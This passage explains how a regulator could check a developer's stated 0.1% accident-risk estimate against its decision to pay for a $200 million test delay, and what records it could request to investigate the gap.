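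The next step is to compare the answers with what the company does. Suppose a developer's directors tell the regulator that the chance of an accident that would cost the company $20 billion is 0.1%. A month later, the developer accepts a $200 million delay for tests that it expects to halve that chance. The delay makes financial sense only if the directors put the chance at 2% or more, at least twenty times what they told the regulator.

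The regulator should then investigate the difference. It could ask for the customer contracts, the test results and the papers the directors read before they approved the delay. If a large customer insisted on the tests, the directors may have believed the 0.1% figure all along. If the papers include a memo that puts the chance at 3%, the regulator can ask the directors when they read it and why they gave a lower figure.
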